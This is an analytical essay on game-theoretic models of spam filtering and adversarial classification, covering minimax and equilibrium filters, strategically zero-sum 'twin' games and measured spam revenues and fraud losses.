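In *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002) assumed that the designer knows only the means and covariances of each class, which are the average of each number that describes a message and how those numbers vary together. Their method chooses the linear boundary that minimises the worst-case probability of misclassification over all distributions with those means and covariances. It takes about as much computation as training a support vector machine.

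A standard inequality shows how cautious this is. If spam scores average *m* above the threshold with standard deviation σ, then the evasion rate can be as high as

1 / (1 + (*m*/σ)²).

For *m*/σ = 3 the worst-case error is 10%, whereas a bell curve would give 0.13%. The worst case puts a tenth of the spam exactly on the threshold and the rest a little above the average. The method protects the designer from a wrong assumption about the shape of the data, but not fully from spammers, who can change the means and covariances by rewriting their messages.

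Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, let the opponent delete features, such as words, and built classifiers that are as resistant as possible to the most damaging deletions. Suppose a message contains three suspicious words and the filter needs 4 points to label it spam. Weights of 6, 1 and 1 give the same total as weights of 3, 3 and 2. If the spammer removes the most heavily weighted word, the first set leaves 2 points and the message gets through, while the second leaves 5 and the filter still catches it. Globerson and Roweis applied their method to spam and to handwritten digits.

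*Convex Learning with Invariances* (Teo, Globerson and colleagues, 2007) extended the idea from deletions to other transformations. The designer specifies changes that should not affect a message's class, and training measures the classifier's loss on the version of each message that it handles worst. There may be too many versions to list, so the method adds versions that the classifier handles badly as it finds them. The training problem remains convex, which makes it practical to solve.

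According to Brückner and Scheffer, studies found that classifiers designed for deleted or transformed features outperformed those trained as if no adversary existed.

### Malice and ignorance

Brückner and Scheffer give two reasons for using a minimax strategy. The opponent may want to do as much harm as possible, or the designer may have no information about what the opponent wants. Globerson and Roweis also considered failing sensors, which have no aims, so only the designer's lack of information can justify planning for the worst case there.

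Ignorance about the spammer is still a good reason to choose a cautious filter when the total is not fixed. The 0.4 limit on the evasion rate comes from the evasion rates in the table, not the spammer's payoff, so it holds whatever the spammer's aims are. But without a fixed total, the designer cannot be sure that a competent spammer will push the evasion rate up to that limit, and a less cautious filter may do better.

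Suppose the spammer sells pills through a website, so every message needs a link and an attachment would earn nothing. A designer who knows this can always check links, and only 45 of the day's 450 spam messages will get through. The minimax filter, which still picks its check by coin toss, lets through 180, or 135 more. But if the designer is wrong and the fraud is in attachments, always checking links lets through 315.

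Brückner and Scheffer call minimax "overly pessimistic" against opponents who pursue their own interests, and recommend the equilibrium strategy if there is only one equilibrium. They also warn that the equilibrium strategy can do worse than minimax against an opponent who accepts a loss to cause harm. In a constant-sum game, every equilibrium strategy is also a minimax strategy, so the designer does not have to choose between them.

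## False-alarm and editing costs that leave the best moves unchanged

If the payoffs include the costs of false alarms and of editing spam to disguise it, they no longer sum to a constant. The game can still be strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game if each player's added cost depends only on that player's own move. False-alarm costs meet this condition when the spammer cannot alter legitimate mail. Editing costs meet it because the spammer edits the message before the filter classifies it.

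### The strict or lenient filter with costs

In the earlier example, the strict filter let through plain spam with probability 0.1 and disguised spam with probability 0.5, and the lenient filter let them through with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7. Now suppose strictness lowers the filter's payoff by 0.25 and disguise lowers the spammer's payoff by 0.15, in the same units as the evasion rate. With 450 spam messages a day, a reduction of 0.25 is as bad as delivering about 112 of them. If the strict filter mislabels 11 more legitimate messages a day than the lenient one, each of these extra errors counts about as much as ten delivered spam messages.

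The filter's payoff is now the negative of the evasion rate, minus any cost of strictness. The spammer's payoff is the evasion rate, minus any cost of disguise.

| | Plain spam | Disguised spam |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | −0.35, 0.10 | −0.75, 0.35 |
| Lenient filter | −0.60, 0.60 | −0.70, 0.55 |

The totals in the four cells are −0.25, −0.40, 0 and −0.15. The costs also change the players' best moves. Without them, the filter did best to be strict and the spammer did best to disguise spam, whatever the other player did. With them, the spammer disguises spam if the filter is strict, but the filter then becomes lenient. The spammer responds by no longer disguising spam, and the filter becomes strict again, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium.

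If a share *r* of spam is plain, strictness lowers the evasion rate by 0.2 + 0.3*r* on average (0.5 for plain spam and 0.2 for disguised spam). This equals the cost of strictness, 0.25, when *r* = 1/6. If the filter is strict with probability *q*, disguise raises the evasion rate by 0.1 + 0.3*q*, which equals the cost of disguise, 0.15, when *q* = 1/6. These values of *r* and *q* give the mixed equilibrium, where the filter's payoff is −0.683 and the spammer's is 0.517. About 289 of the 450 messages get through, compared with 225 when neither player had costs.

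How often each player chooses each move depends on the other player's cost. If the cost of strictness rises to 0.35, the filter is still strict one time in six, but the spammer now sends plain spam half the time.

Giving a player a bonus that depends only on the opponent's move doesn't change the player's best responses (Tewolde). We can therefore make this game zero-sum by giving the filter 0.15 whenever the spam is disguised and the spammer 0.25 whenever the filter is strict.

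| | Plain spam | Disguised spam |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | −0.35, 0.35 | −0.60, 0.60 |
| Lenient filter | −0.60, 0.60 | −0.55, 0.55 |

With the bonuses added, strictness is still worth 0.25 more than leniency against plain spam and 0.05 less against disguised spam. The spammer's comparisons are also unchanged, so both probabilities are still 1/6. We can call the second table the zero-sum twin of the first.

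### A test that uses four cells at a time

Let *u*_F(*x*, *y*) and *u*_S(*x*, *y*) be the payoffs of the filter and the spammer when the filter plays *x* and the spammer plays *y*. A game has a zero-sum twin if there are positive weights *a* and *b* such that

*a* *u*_F(*x*, *y*) + *b* *u*_S(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*),

where *f* depends only on the filter's move and *g* only on the spammer's. To build the twin, multiply the filter's payoff by *a* and subtract *g*(*y*), which the filter cannot influence. Then multiply the spammer's payoff by *b* and subtract *f*(*x*), which the spammer cannot influence. The new payoffs add up to zero.

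There is a way to check this condition without finding *f* and *g*. Write *W* for the weighted sum on the left, and pick any two filter moves *x* and *x*′ and any two spammer moves *y* and *y*′. The condition holds exactly when

*W*(*x*, *y*) − *W*(*x*, *y*′) − *W*(*x*′, *y*) + *W*(*x*′, *y*′) = 0

for every such choice of four cells. Each value of *f* and *g* appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel, and anything left over must come from an interaction between the two moves. With weights of 1, the totals in the first table give −0.25 + 0.40 − 0 − 0.15 = 0.

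Calculated separately for each player, this cross-difference is 0.3 for the filter and −0.3 for the spammer in the example. Suitable weights exist if the two numbers have opposite signs and the same ratio in every set of four cells (where one is zero, the other must be too). A game with two moves each has only one such set, so opposite signs are enough. The two drivers on a narrow road fail this test. If each gets 1 for passing safely and 0 for a crash, the cross-difference is 2 for both, and no positive weights can make the two cancel.

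Moulin and Vial (1978) introduced this class of games in *Strategically zero-sum games*. Heyman and Gupta (2019) restate the theory in *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games*. They credit Moulin and Vial with the converse result that if the players rank all their mixed strategies the same way in two games, the games can differ only by rescaling and by bonuses of Tewolde's kind.

That converse needs an exception for games in which one move is always best. In the original example without costs, strictness gained the filter 0.5 against plain spam and 0.2 against disguised spam. If we swap these two gains, strict still beats lenient in both columns, so the filter ranks its mixed strategies as before. But its cross-difference changes from 0.3 to −0.3, the same sign as the spammer's, so the game fails the test. A game that passes the test therefore has the same best responses as a zero-sum game, but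 a game that fails it may have them too.

Adversarial games, also called strictly competitive, are a narrower class. The economist Robert Aumann and several textbooks asserted without proof that they are zero-sum games in other units. *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, by Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, gives two proofs. One rescales both players' payoff tables to run from 0 to 1 and shows that the tables must then match, apart from the sign. Khan and colleagues, who extended the result to infinite sets of moves, point out that the players' preferences must be opposed over random mixtures as well as individual cells. The spam game with costs still has a zero-sum twin, but it is not strictly competitive, since both players prefer a lenient filter with plain spam to a strict filter with disguised spam.

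Having a twin makes a game much easier to solve. Linear programming, a fast and standard optimisation method, finds the equilibria of zero-sum games, whereas Heyman and Gupta note that finding an equilibrium of a general two-player game is hard in the worst case. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, show that a finite two-player game with a twin has either one equilibrium or infinitely many. Their examples include contests for a prize where the chances of winning add up to 1 and each contestant bears the cost of their own effort. Filtering with costs has the same structure, with each spam message as the prize.

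### The costs in the first spam game

In the game that Dalvi and colleagues proposed, the filter receives a payoff for each message that depends on the true class and the label, with a deduction for every feature of the message that it measures. Measuring is expensive in fields such as counter-terrorism but almost free in email. The spammer receives a payoff for each spam message that gets through, with a deduction for every edit.

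In their spam tests, the filter gained 1 for each correct label and lost 1 for each spam message it delivered. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each false alarm, depending on the test. The spammer gained 20 for each delivered message and nothing for a caught one.

This game passes the four-cell test with weights of 10 for the filter and 1 for the spammer. A caught spam message contributes 10 × 1 + 0 = 10 to the weighted sum, and a delivered one contributes 10 × (−1) + 20 = 10. The rest of the sum comes from the filter's result on legitimate mail, which the spammer cannot change, and the spammer's editing costs, which the filter cannot change. The argument still holds with feature costs if the filter measures the same features in every message.

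Dalvi and colleagues did not use this equivalence. They judged an equilibrium generally impossible to compute, because the number of possible strategies is doubly exponential in the number of features and the best methods for general games take time exponential in the number of strategies. Using the equivalent zero-sum game would avoid the exponential dependence on the number of strategies, but there would still be too many strategies for the calculation to be feasible.

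They solved a single round instead. The filter starts as a naive Bayes classifier, which scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail and adds up the scores. The payoffs determine the threshold. With a penalty of 10 for a false alarm, the filter labels a message spam only if the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5 to 1. With a penalty of 1,000, the odds must exceed 500.5 to 1.

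The spammer then finds the lowest-cost set of edits that brings a message below the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than the 20 gained from delivery. Finally, the filter recalculates the probability that each incoming message is spam. To do this, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages whose lowest-cost edits would produce exactly that message. Since the spammer makes no unnecessary edits, undoing any one of them would push the message back above the threshold, so the filter has far fewer possible originals to check.

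One test set came from a linguistics mailing list and contained 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed when a false alarm cost 10.

| Spammer's edits | Standard filter | Filter that anticipates the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

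The standard filter missed 94 unedited spam messages, so anticipating the spammer undid almost all the damage from added words and most of the damage from synonyms. The standard filter mislabelled two legitimate messages as spam, while the filter that anticipated the spammer mislabelled one in the synonym test and none in the other two. Dalvi and colleagues explain that spammers rarely send spam unedited, so a legitimate message that looks like unedited spam becomes less suspicious.

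These results are close to a best case for the filter. It had exact information about the simulated spammer's costs and method, and the spammer assumed that the filter was still the standard one.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep adapting, with the spammer always treating the filter as naive Bayes. In the version with added words, the filter's average payoff kept alternating between two values. Words that indicated legitimate mail in one round appeared in so much spam that they indicated spam in the next. The spammer then stopped using them, and they indicated legitimate mail again. The strict-or-lenient filter with costs cycles in a similar way if each player keeps switching to the best response to the other's last move.

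### Thresholds on the attacker's reward

Dritsoula and colleagues looked for an equilibrium in mixed strategies. In their model, the classifier faces an attacker with probability *p* and otherwise a normal user who has no strategy. The attacker picks one attack *v* from a finite list, earns a reward *R*(*v*), and loses *c*_d if the classifier detects the attack:

attacker's payoff = *R*(*v*) − *c*_d × (probability of detection).

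The classifier's payoff is the negative of this, minus a cost for false alarms:

classifier's payoff = −(attacker's payoff) − ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × *c*_fa × (false-alarm rate).

The attacker keeps the reward even if the classifier detects the attack. This assumption fits a malicious app that earns money until the app store removes it, but not ordinary spam, which earns nothing if the filter catches it.

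The two payoffs add up to the false-alarm term, which depends only on the classifier's move. Giving the attacker a bonus of the same size makes the game zero-sum. Dritsoula and colleagues treat it as technically important that the attacker loses exactly what the classifier gains from detection, but the four-cell test shows that a fixed ratio is enough. If the attacker lost 2 from detection and the classifier gained 6, we could multiply the attacker's payoff by three.

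With *n* possible attacks there are 2^*n* possible classifiers, since each attack can be flagged or not. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the classifier loses nothing by choosing among only *n* + 1 of them, those that flag every attack whose reward reaches some threshold, including one that flags nothing. For 20 attacks, that means 21 classifiers instead of 1,048,576.

Their proof first shows that the classifier's random choice affects the payoffs only through the probability of detecting each attack. At equilibrium, that probability cannot fall as the attack's reward rises. If a more rewarding attack were less likely to be detected, the attacker would never use the less rewarding one, and flagging it would only cause false alarms. (This step assumes that normal users sometimes behave in the same way as each attack.) A mixture of thresholds can produce any detection probabilities that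 rise with the reward. For example, to detect attacks with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.75, the classifier can set the threshold at 2 a quarter of the time, set it at 3 half the time, and flag nothing otherwise.

The equilibrium odds follow from making each player indifferent, as in the strict-or-lenient game. An attacker who uses several different attacks must get the same payoff from each, so an attack that earns 1 more must be 1/*c*_d more likely to be detected. That difference is the probability of the threshold between the two attacks. For the classifier, flagging *v* gains *c*_d times the probability that an attacker uses it, and costs ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × *c*_fa times the probability *P*_N(*v*) that a normal user behaves that way. If the classifier flags *v* only some of the time, these must be equal:

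probability of attack *v* = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*c*_fa/*c*_d) × *P*_N(*v*).

The attacker thus imitates normal users, but only those whose behaviour would be most rewarding for an attacker.

In one example, users can access a valuable server up to 100 times, and each access is worth 1 to an attacker. Normal users access it 20 times on average. One user in five is an attacker, the detection cost is 120 and the false-alarm cost is 140. The factor in front of *P*_N(*v*) is then 4 × 140/120, or about 4.67. Since the attacker's probabilities must add up to 1, the attacker can imitate only the busiest 21% or so of normal users, those with 23 or more accesses. By the same formulas, the classifier uses each threshold from 24 to 100 with probability 1/120. It flags nobody the remaining 36% of the time, so even an attacker who accesses the server 100 times escapes detection that often.

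Dritsoula and colleagues also tested whether the classifier benefits from observing a second feature of users' behaviour. Observing it raised the classifier's payoff while the attacker did not know about it, but most of the gain disappeared once the attacker adapted.

### Two more models that pass the test

Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, study a classifier that sees *n* observations from one source before making a single decision. Normal users generate the observations from a fixed probability distribution. An attacker chooses a different distribution *q* from a given set and pays a cost *c*(*q*). The attacker's payoff is the probability of evading detection minus *c*(*q*). The classifier's payoff is minus that same probability, minus a weight γ times the false-alarm rate. The sum is

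−*c*(*q*) − γ × (false-alarm rate),

which is one term for each player's own move, so the game has a zero-sum twin.

Yasodharan and Loiseau are too pessimistic when they write that they cannot inherit any of the "nice properties" of zero-sum games and cannot compute the equilibrium. In their own experiments, they limit the attacker to 100 distributions and the classifier to threshold rules, then solve the "zero-sum equivalent game" by linear programming. Their difficulty comes from the infinite strategy sets, which would remain even if nobody had any costs.

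The attacker's cost affects the result. With many observations, the attacker's choice settles close to the lowest-cost distribution, and errors become rarer at the same exponential rate as if this were the attacker's only option. In one example, normal users produce a 1 half the time and the lowest-cost attack produces a 1 with probability 0.8, so about 13 more observations halve the classifier's error. The theorem requires every available attack to resemble the lowest-cost attack at least as closely as it resembles normal behaviour. In another example that doesn't meet this condition, the error fell at a rate of about 0.032 per observation instead of the 0.111 that the formula gives.

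The test also explains a theorem by Brückner and Scheffer. In this part of their paper, a filter and a spammer have opposite losses on each message, but each also pays a penalty, called a regulariser. The filter's penalty discourages overly complicated models and the spammer's discourages heavy editing. Both players minimise their costs:

filter's cost = loss + filter's penalty,

spammer's cost = −loss + spammer's penalty.

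Brückner and Scheffer note that the penalties stop this from being a zero-sum game. Their Theorem 2 states that if there is a unique equilibrium, the filter can find its part by minimising the worst case of a joint cost:

joint cost = loss + filter's penalty − spammer's penalty.

This joint cost defines the zero-sum twin, in which the spammer's editing penalty is subtracted from the filter's cost. The subtraction does not change which filter is best against given edits. The spammer's own cost differs from minus the joint cost only by the filter's penalty, which does not depend on the edits, so the best edits against a given filter are also unchanged. Every equilibrium of the original game is therefore an equilibrium of the twin, and its filter is a minimax strategy there. The theorem does not need the equilibrium to be unique, but one must exist for the minimax filter to be part of it.

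Minimising the worst case of the joint cost is less cautious than minimising the worst case of the filter's own cost. Under the joint cost, the spammer stops editing when further changes would cost more than they gain, whereas a purely malicious spammer would edit up to the limit.

Brückner and Scheffer also propose a model in which each player has a separate smooth loss. The sum of the two losses on a spam message varies with the message's score, which depends jointly on the filter's weights and the spammer's edits, so the model fails the test.

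### Where a game and its twin differ

A game and its twin have the same best responses, but their payoffs can be quite different. In the strict-or-lenient game with costs, the equilibrium payoffs are −0.683 and 0.517, compared with −0.558 and 0.558 in the twin. A designer who used the twin to estimate the filter's payoff would overestimate it, because the twin adds a bonus for the spammer's disguise costs that the filter never receives.

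One player's gain is no longer always the other's loss. When a lenient filter faces plain spam, the filter gets −0.60 and the spammer gets 0.60. Both do better than at equilibrium because they avoid the costs of strictness and disguise. This outcome would not last, because the filter could gain 0.25 by becoming strict. A mediator who privately recommended a move to each player could not improve on the equilibrium either. Moulin and Vial proved that this holds for every equilibrium in which both players use all their moves, provided the game has a zero-sum twin.

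When the game in Dritsoula and colleagues' model has several equilibria, the classifier's payoff is the same at all of them, but the attacker's can vary. This is because only the attacker's payoff had to change to make the game zero-sum. The classifier's payoff is the same as in the zero-sum version, where every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff.

The same asymmetry determines whether the filter's equilibrium strategy still guarantees its equilibrium payoff against any opponent. The guarantee holds in the model of Dritsoula and colleagues. It fails in the strict-or-lenient game with costs, where the filter's payoffs had to change as well. If a malicious spammer ignores the cost and disguises everything, a filter that is strict one time in six gets −0.708, below its equilibrium payoff of −0.683. A filter that is always lenient is guaranteed at least −0.70. The equilibrium and minimax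 strategies now differ, so the designer has to judge whether spammers care about their own costs.

Finally, the filter can now gain by moving first. Suppose it announces that it will be strict slightly less than one time in six, and spammers believe it. Disguise is then no longer worth its cost, so spammers send only plain spam, and the filter's payoff rises from −0.683 to almost −0.558. The same announcement would gain the filter nothing in the twin.

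## When the spammer's revenue and the recipient's harm differ by message

Adding false-alarm and editing penalties left the spam game strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game because each penalty depended only on the move of the player who incurred it. A message's harm and revenue, however, depend on both players' moves, since the spammer chooses the message and the filter decides whether it arrives. If a phishing message does more harm per dollar earned than an advertisement, the spammer's most profitable message may not be the one that hurts recipients most.

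### When a zero-sum twin exists

Suppose spammers can send several kinds of message. If the filter delivers a message of kind *v*, it does harm *D*(*v*) to the filter's side and earns the spammer *R*(*v*). If the filter blocks it, there is no harm and no revenue. Let *e*(*x*, *v*) be 1 if filter *x* delivers kind *v* and 0 if it blocks it. Then

filter's payoff = −*D*(*v*) × *e*(*x*, *v*) − cost of *x*'s false alarms,

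spammer's payoff = *R*(*v*) × *e*(*x*, *v*) − cost of sending *v*.

As before, add up the two payoffs with positive weights, *a* for the filter and *b* for the spammer. The two costs at the ends of the lines each depend on one player's move, so they can't rule out a twin. The rest of the weighted sum is

[*b* *R*(*v*) − *a* *D*(*v*)] × *e*(*x*, *v*).

To apply the four-cell test, take two filters that treat every kind alike except *v*, which one delivers and the other blocks. Compare them on *v* and on any other kind. Everything cancels except *b* *R*(*v*) − *a* *D*(*v*), which must therefore be zero:

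*D*(*v*) / *R*(*v*) = *b* / *a*.

The weights are the same for every kind of message. So if the filter can block each kind separately, the game has a zero-sum twin only when the harm-to-revenue ratio *D*(*v*)/*R*(*v*) is the same for every kind.

The ratio of harm to revenue can be any positive number, as long as it is the same for every message. Suppose every delivered message does 100 times as much harm as it earns. For an advertisement that earns 1, the two payoffs add up to −99 if it arrives and 0 if it doesn't, so the filter's loss doesn't equal the spammer's gain. But multiplying the spammer's payoffs by 100 makes both totals 0 without changing any best response. Leaving sending costs aside, the message that earns the most against a given filter also does the most harm, so a designer can still plan for the worst case.

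The condition is weaker for a filter that can only deliver everything or block everything. For such a filter, *b* *R*(*v*) − *a* *D*(*v*) must be the same for every kind of spam, but it doesn't have to be zero. Differences between kinds matter less because the filter can't block one kind and deliver another.

### An advertisement and a phishing message

Suppose a delivered advertisement does 1 unit of harm and earns 1, while a delivered phishing message does 20 units of harm and earns 2. The harm-to-revenue ratio is 1 for advertisements and 10 for phishing, so a twin would need *b* = *a* for advertisements and *b* = 10*a* for phishing. No twin exists, therefore, if the filter can block the two kinds separately.

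The filter has a limit on false alarms, and blocking either all the advertisements or all the phishing would use it up. If the filter blocks a share *q* of the phishing, it can block at most 1 − *q* of the advertisements. If it blocks that many, it delivers a share *q* of the advertisements and 1 − *q* of the phishing. The table shows the average result for each message the spammer sends.

| Share of phishing blocked (*q*) | Harm if it's an advertisement | Harm if it's phishing | Revenue if it's an advertisement | Revenue if it's phishing | Spammer's choice |
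|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | Phishing |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Advertisement |
| 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.095 | Advertisement |

In the middle row, phishing would do more than eight times as much harm as advertising, but the spammer earns more from advertising. This happens for any *q* between 2/3 and 20/21 (about 0.952).

Comparing delivery rates gives the same range. Phishing earns twice as much per delivered message, so the spammer prefers advertisements once they are more than twice as likely to get through. Phishing does 20 times as much harm, so advertisements are the worse threat only once they are more than 20 times as likely to get through. When advertisements are between 2 and 20 times as likely to get through, the spammer prefers to send them, but phishing would do more harm. If the harm ratio equaled the revenue ratio, this range would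 not exist.

A designer who plans for the worst case picks *q* = 20/21, where both kinds of message do the same harm. The loss is 0.952 units per message, or about 429 units a day if spammers send 450 messages. A designer who knows the revenues, and knows that spammers will test the filter before choosing, can set *q* to 0.7. Spammers still send advertisements, and the daily loss falls to 315 units.

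If neither player can see the other's choice, the equilibrium has *q* = 2/3, and one message in 21 is phishing. The filter's loss is again 0.952, but its equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees this result, since a spammer who sent only phishing would raise the loss to 6.67. Both players do better when the filter moves first and sets *q* at 0.7. The filter's loss then falls from 0.952 to 0.7, and the spammer's revenue rises from 0.667 to 0.7.

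The equilibrium value, *q* = 2/3, minimises the most a spammer can earn, so a designer can still find it by solving a zero-sum game over revenue instead of harm. If each phishing message in the spammer's mix is counted ten times, the total revenue of the reweighted mix equals the total harm of the real one, so the same filter minimises both. Reweighting also doesn't change which kinds of message the spammer is willing to send. This works because false alarms have a fixed limit. If they carried a penalty instead, reweighting would change how much spam counts relative to false alarms, and the filter's best choice could change too.

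### An attacker who profits even when caught

Dritsoula and colleagues let the harm from an attack, *D*(*v*), differ from its reward, *R*(*v*), with no condition on their ratio. Their attacker keeps the reward even when detected and loses only a fixed amount *c*_d, which the classifier gains. For simplicity they first set the harm equal to the reward, but they point out that any other *D*(*v*) would change only the classifier's payoff.

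This is because the harm is already done when the classifier decides. If advertisements and phishing worked this way, the filter would suffer 20 units of harm from each phishing message whatever it did, and it would gain *c*_d from flagging it, the same as from flagging an advertisement. The harm depends only on the attacker's move, so for the classifier it is the kind of bonus or penalty that Tewolde showed to be harmless.

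Detecting ordinary spam prevents both the harm and the revenue. In the terms of Dritsoula and colleagues' model, the spammer loses *R*(*v*) when caught and the filter avoids losing *D*(*v*), so the stakes vary by message and differ between the players. Dritsoula and colleagues list spam filtering among the model's applications, but they state as a limitation that it cannot capture an email marked as spam, because the user never sees it. The model better fits a publisher of fake news, who has already collected advertising money by the time a platform identifies the story as false.

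They also place tax audits outside their model, because the fine usually depends on how much income the taxpayer hid, whereas their *c*_d is the same for every attack. Audits are still closer to a zero-sum game than spam is. The tax authority gains whatever the taxpayer pays, so the amounts at stake are equal in every case and the four-cell test is satisfied, while spam satisfies it only if harm is proportional to revenue. Their result that the classifier needs only thresholds on the attacker's reward may not hold for audits, although they expect that ranking the attacks differently would make such a game tractable.

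### What one botnet earned

Spam revenue is hard to observe because spammers don't publish accounts. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured it by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent spam. They changed the links in some of Storm's messages so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site.

Over 26 days, almost 350 million messages advertising an online pharmacy led to 28 sales, or one for every 12.5 million messages. The researchers took no money and counted a visit to the purchase page as a sale, so the true number could have been lower. The purchases would have come to $2,731.88, about $7.80 per million messages.

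At the time, spam delivery reportedly cost just under $80 per million messages, so hiring someone to send this campaign would have cost about ten times what it brought in. Kanich and colleagues suggest that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy for their own profit, because the pharmacy messages went to much the same addresses as the messages that spread Storm itself. The researchers estimated that they had handled only about 1.5% of the botnet, which implies pharmacy sales of about $7,000 a day across the whole botnet.

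The messages that spread Storm were disguised as electronic postcards or April Fool's jokes to get recipients to install malicious software. The researchers replaced the software with a harmless program, which 541 computers ran. There were roughly 120 million of these messages, so about one in 220,000 succeeded, more than 50 times the rate for the pharmacy messages.

Each success was worth much less to a spammer. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) gave the going price of hijacked computers as roughly $200 per thousand in Western countries and $5 to $10 per thousand in Asia. At the Western price of 20 cents each, 541 computers would sell for $108, or about 90 cents per million messages sent. Storm's operators may have valued them more, since they needed computers to send spam. If cleaning up an infected computer takes $20 worth of work, the harm is 100 times the sale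 price. There is no reason to expect the same ratio for a pharmacy message, which mildly annoys most of the people who see it and very rarely leads to a purchase of about $100.

The filters in the study also let some kinds of spam through more often than others. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail put 0.00683% of the pharmacy messages in the inbox but only 0.00176% of the postcards, a ratio of about 4. Barracuda's commercial filter let pharmacy messages through at about 16 times the rate of April Fool messages. Both ratios fall within the range of 2 to 20 in which the spammer's choice and the filter's worst case differ in the invented example, although real harms and revenues would give a different range. Kanich and colleagues warn against using these rates to compare filters, or their sales figures to describe any other campaign.

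### A hundred dollars of harm for each dollar earned

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The ratio is roughly 100 to 1. It would be higher if it included costs outside the United States or counted profit instead of gross revenue. Rao and Reiley consider their cost estimate conservative, since other authors often cite $50 billion.

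An overall ratio of 100 to 1 between harm and revenue is strong evidence against the idea that spammers gain what everyone else loses, but we can't tell from it alone whether the game has a zero-sum twin. If every message did 100 times as much harm as it earned, the game would have a twin and the worst-case analysis would still hold. But the ratio could also be an average of very different ratios. If half of all revenue came from messages with a ratio of 10 and half from messages with a ratio of 190, the overall ratio would still be 100, but the game would have no twin.

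Total cost also differs from *D*(*v*), the extra harm from delivering one more message. A company that buys a filter pays for it whether or not a particular message gets through. That spending is part of what spam costs society, but it doesn't affect which messages the filter should block.

### Fraud losses in 2025

Americans reported losing $20.877 billion to online crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), which summarises the annual report of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). IC3 received the most complaints about phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity), 191,561, but phishing is not among its ten costliest crimes. The tenth, card and cheque fraud, accounted for $282 million in losses, so the average loss per phishing complaint was below about $1,500.

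Losses in other categories were far larger. Investment fraud cost $8.6 billion across 72,984 complaints, or about $118,000 each. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to send money, cost almost $3.05 billion, according to CyberScoop, mostly through wire transfers. Extortion cost $122.5 million across 89,129 complaints, or about $1,400 each.

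These are losses per complaint, not per delivered email. Many of the frauds began by telephone or on social media, and the FBI may count a theft that started with a phishing message in another category. Still, the harm from a successful fraud varies by a factor of 80 or more.

A large loss can come with a low harm-to-revenue ratio. When a company wires $100,000 to a fraudster, the fraudster receives about as much as the company loses. Unless the disruption is also expensive, the ratio is close to 1, far below Rao and Reiley's average of 100. For this kind of fraud, the invented example may therefore have the ratios backwards, with the advertisement doing more harm per dollar earned. The condition for a twin fails in either case, but if the ratios are backwards, spammers may send fraud when advertisements would do recipients more harm in total.

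Language models have made deceptive messages easier to write. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* reports that the FBI's 2025 figures, the first to include a section on artificial intelligence, show 22,364 complaints of AI-enabled fraud and losses of nearly $893 million. That is about $40,000 per complaint, roughly twice the average for all complaints, though the difference may come from the kinds of fraud in which victims notice AI.

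A lower cost of writing messages doesn't by itself affect whether the game has a twin, because that cost, like the cost of editing a message, depends only on the spammer's move. It can change which messages spammers send and make small campaigns worthwhile. If machine-written text also persuades more recipients, it raises both *D*(*v*) and *R*(*v*), but their ratio changes only if one rises proportionally more than the other.

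### Acting on payments and sending costs

Measurements of the spam trade show that a filter designer can hurt spammers in ways other than stopping more spam. In a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, stopping more spam would be the only way.

Levchenko and colleagues followed the links in three months of spam from 2010 and made more than 100 purchases of medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Spammers could easily replace most other things they needed. A web address cost under $1 when bought in bulk, and basic hosting from companies that ignored complaints could cost as little as $30 a month. But opening a new account for card payments took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept spammers as customers.

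Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) called the finding in its title valuable but cautioned that closing the three banks would not end spam, because a significant part of it doesn't directly sell goods.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, studied what happened when brand owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks about the sellers' accounts. Their data include 48 accounts that went out of use after a complaint and 185 that went out of use without one. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from the same seller.

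| Next purchase | After a complaint | Without a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 5 (10%) | 67 (36%) |
| Went through a different bank | 33 (69%) | 84 (45%) |
| Never succeeded | 10 (21%) | 34 (18%) |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks. The share that stopped selling was only slightly higher after a complaint, and the whole increase came from pirated software, where purchases stopped in 6 of 16 cases after a complaint and 8 of 44 without one. For medicines, the share was slightly lower after a complaint (4 of 32, compared with 26 of 141 without one). The difference may be because the software brand owners pursued every new account, while those acting against pharmacies were less thorough. One participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "The sun is setting on the OEM era", OEM being the trade's name for pirated software.

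Changing banks is also expensive. Banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of the merchants' revenue for three to six months, and a seller who has to leave may lose that money, in many cases more than $1 million. Some pharmacies asked new customers for photo identification to keep out test buyers, but this also drove away real customers. A spammer who earned commission from one of these pharmacies reported that only about 10% of orders were now going through. These losses did not depend on filters catching more messages.

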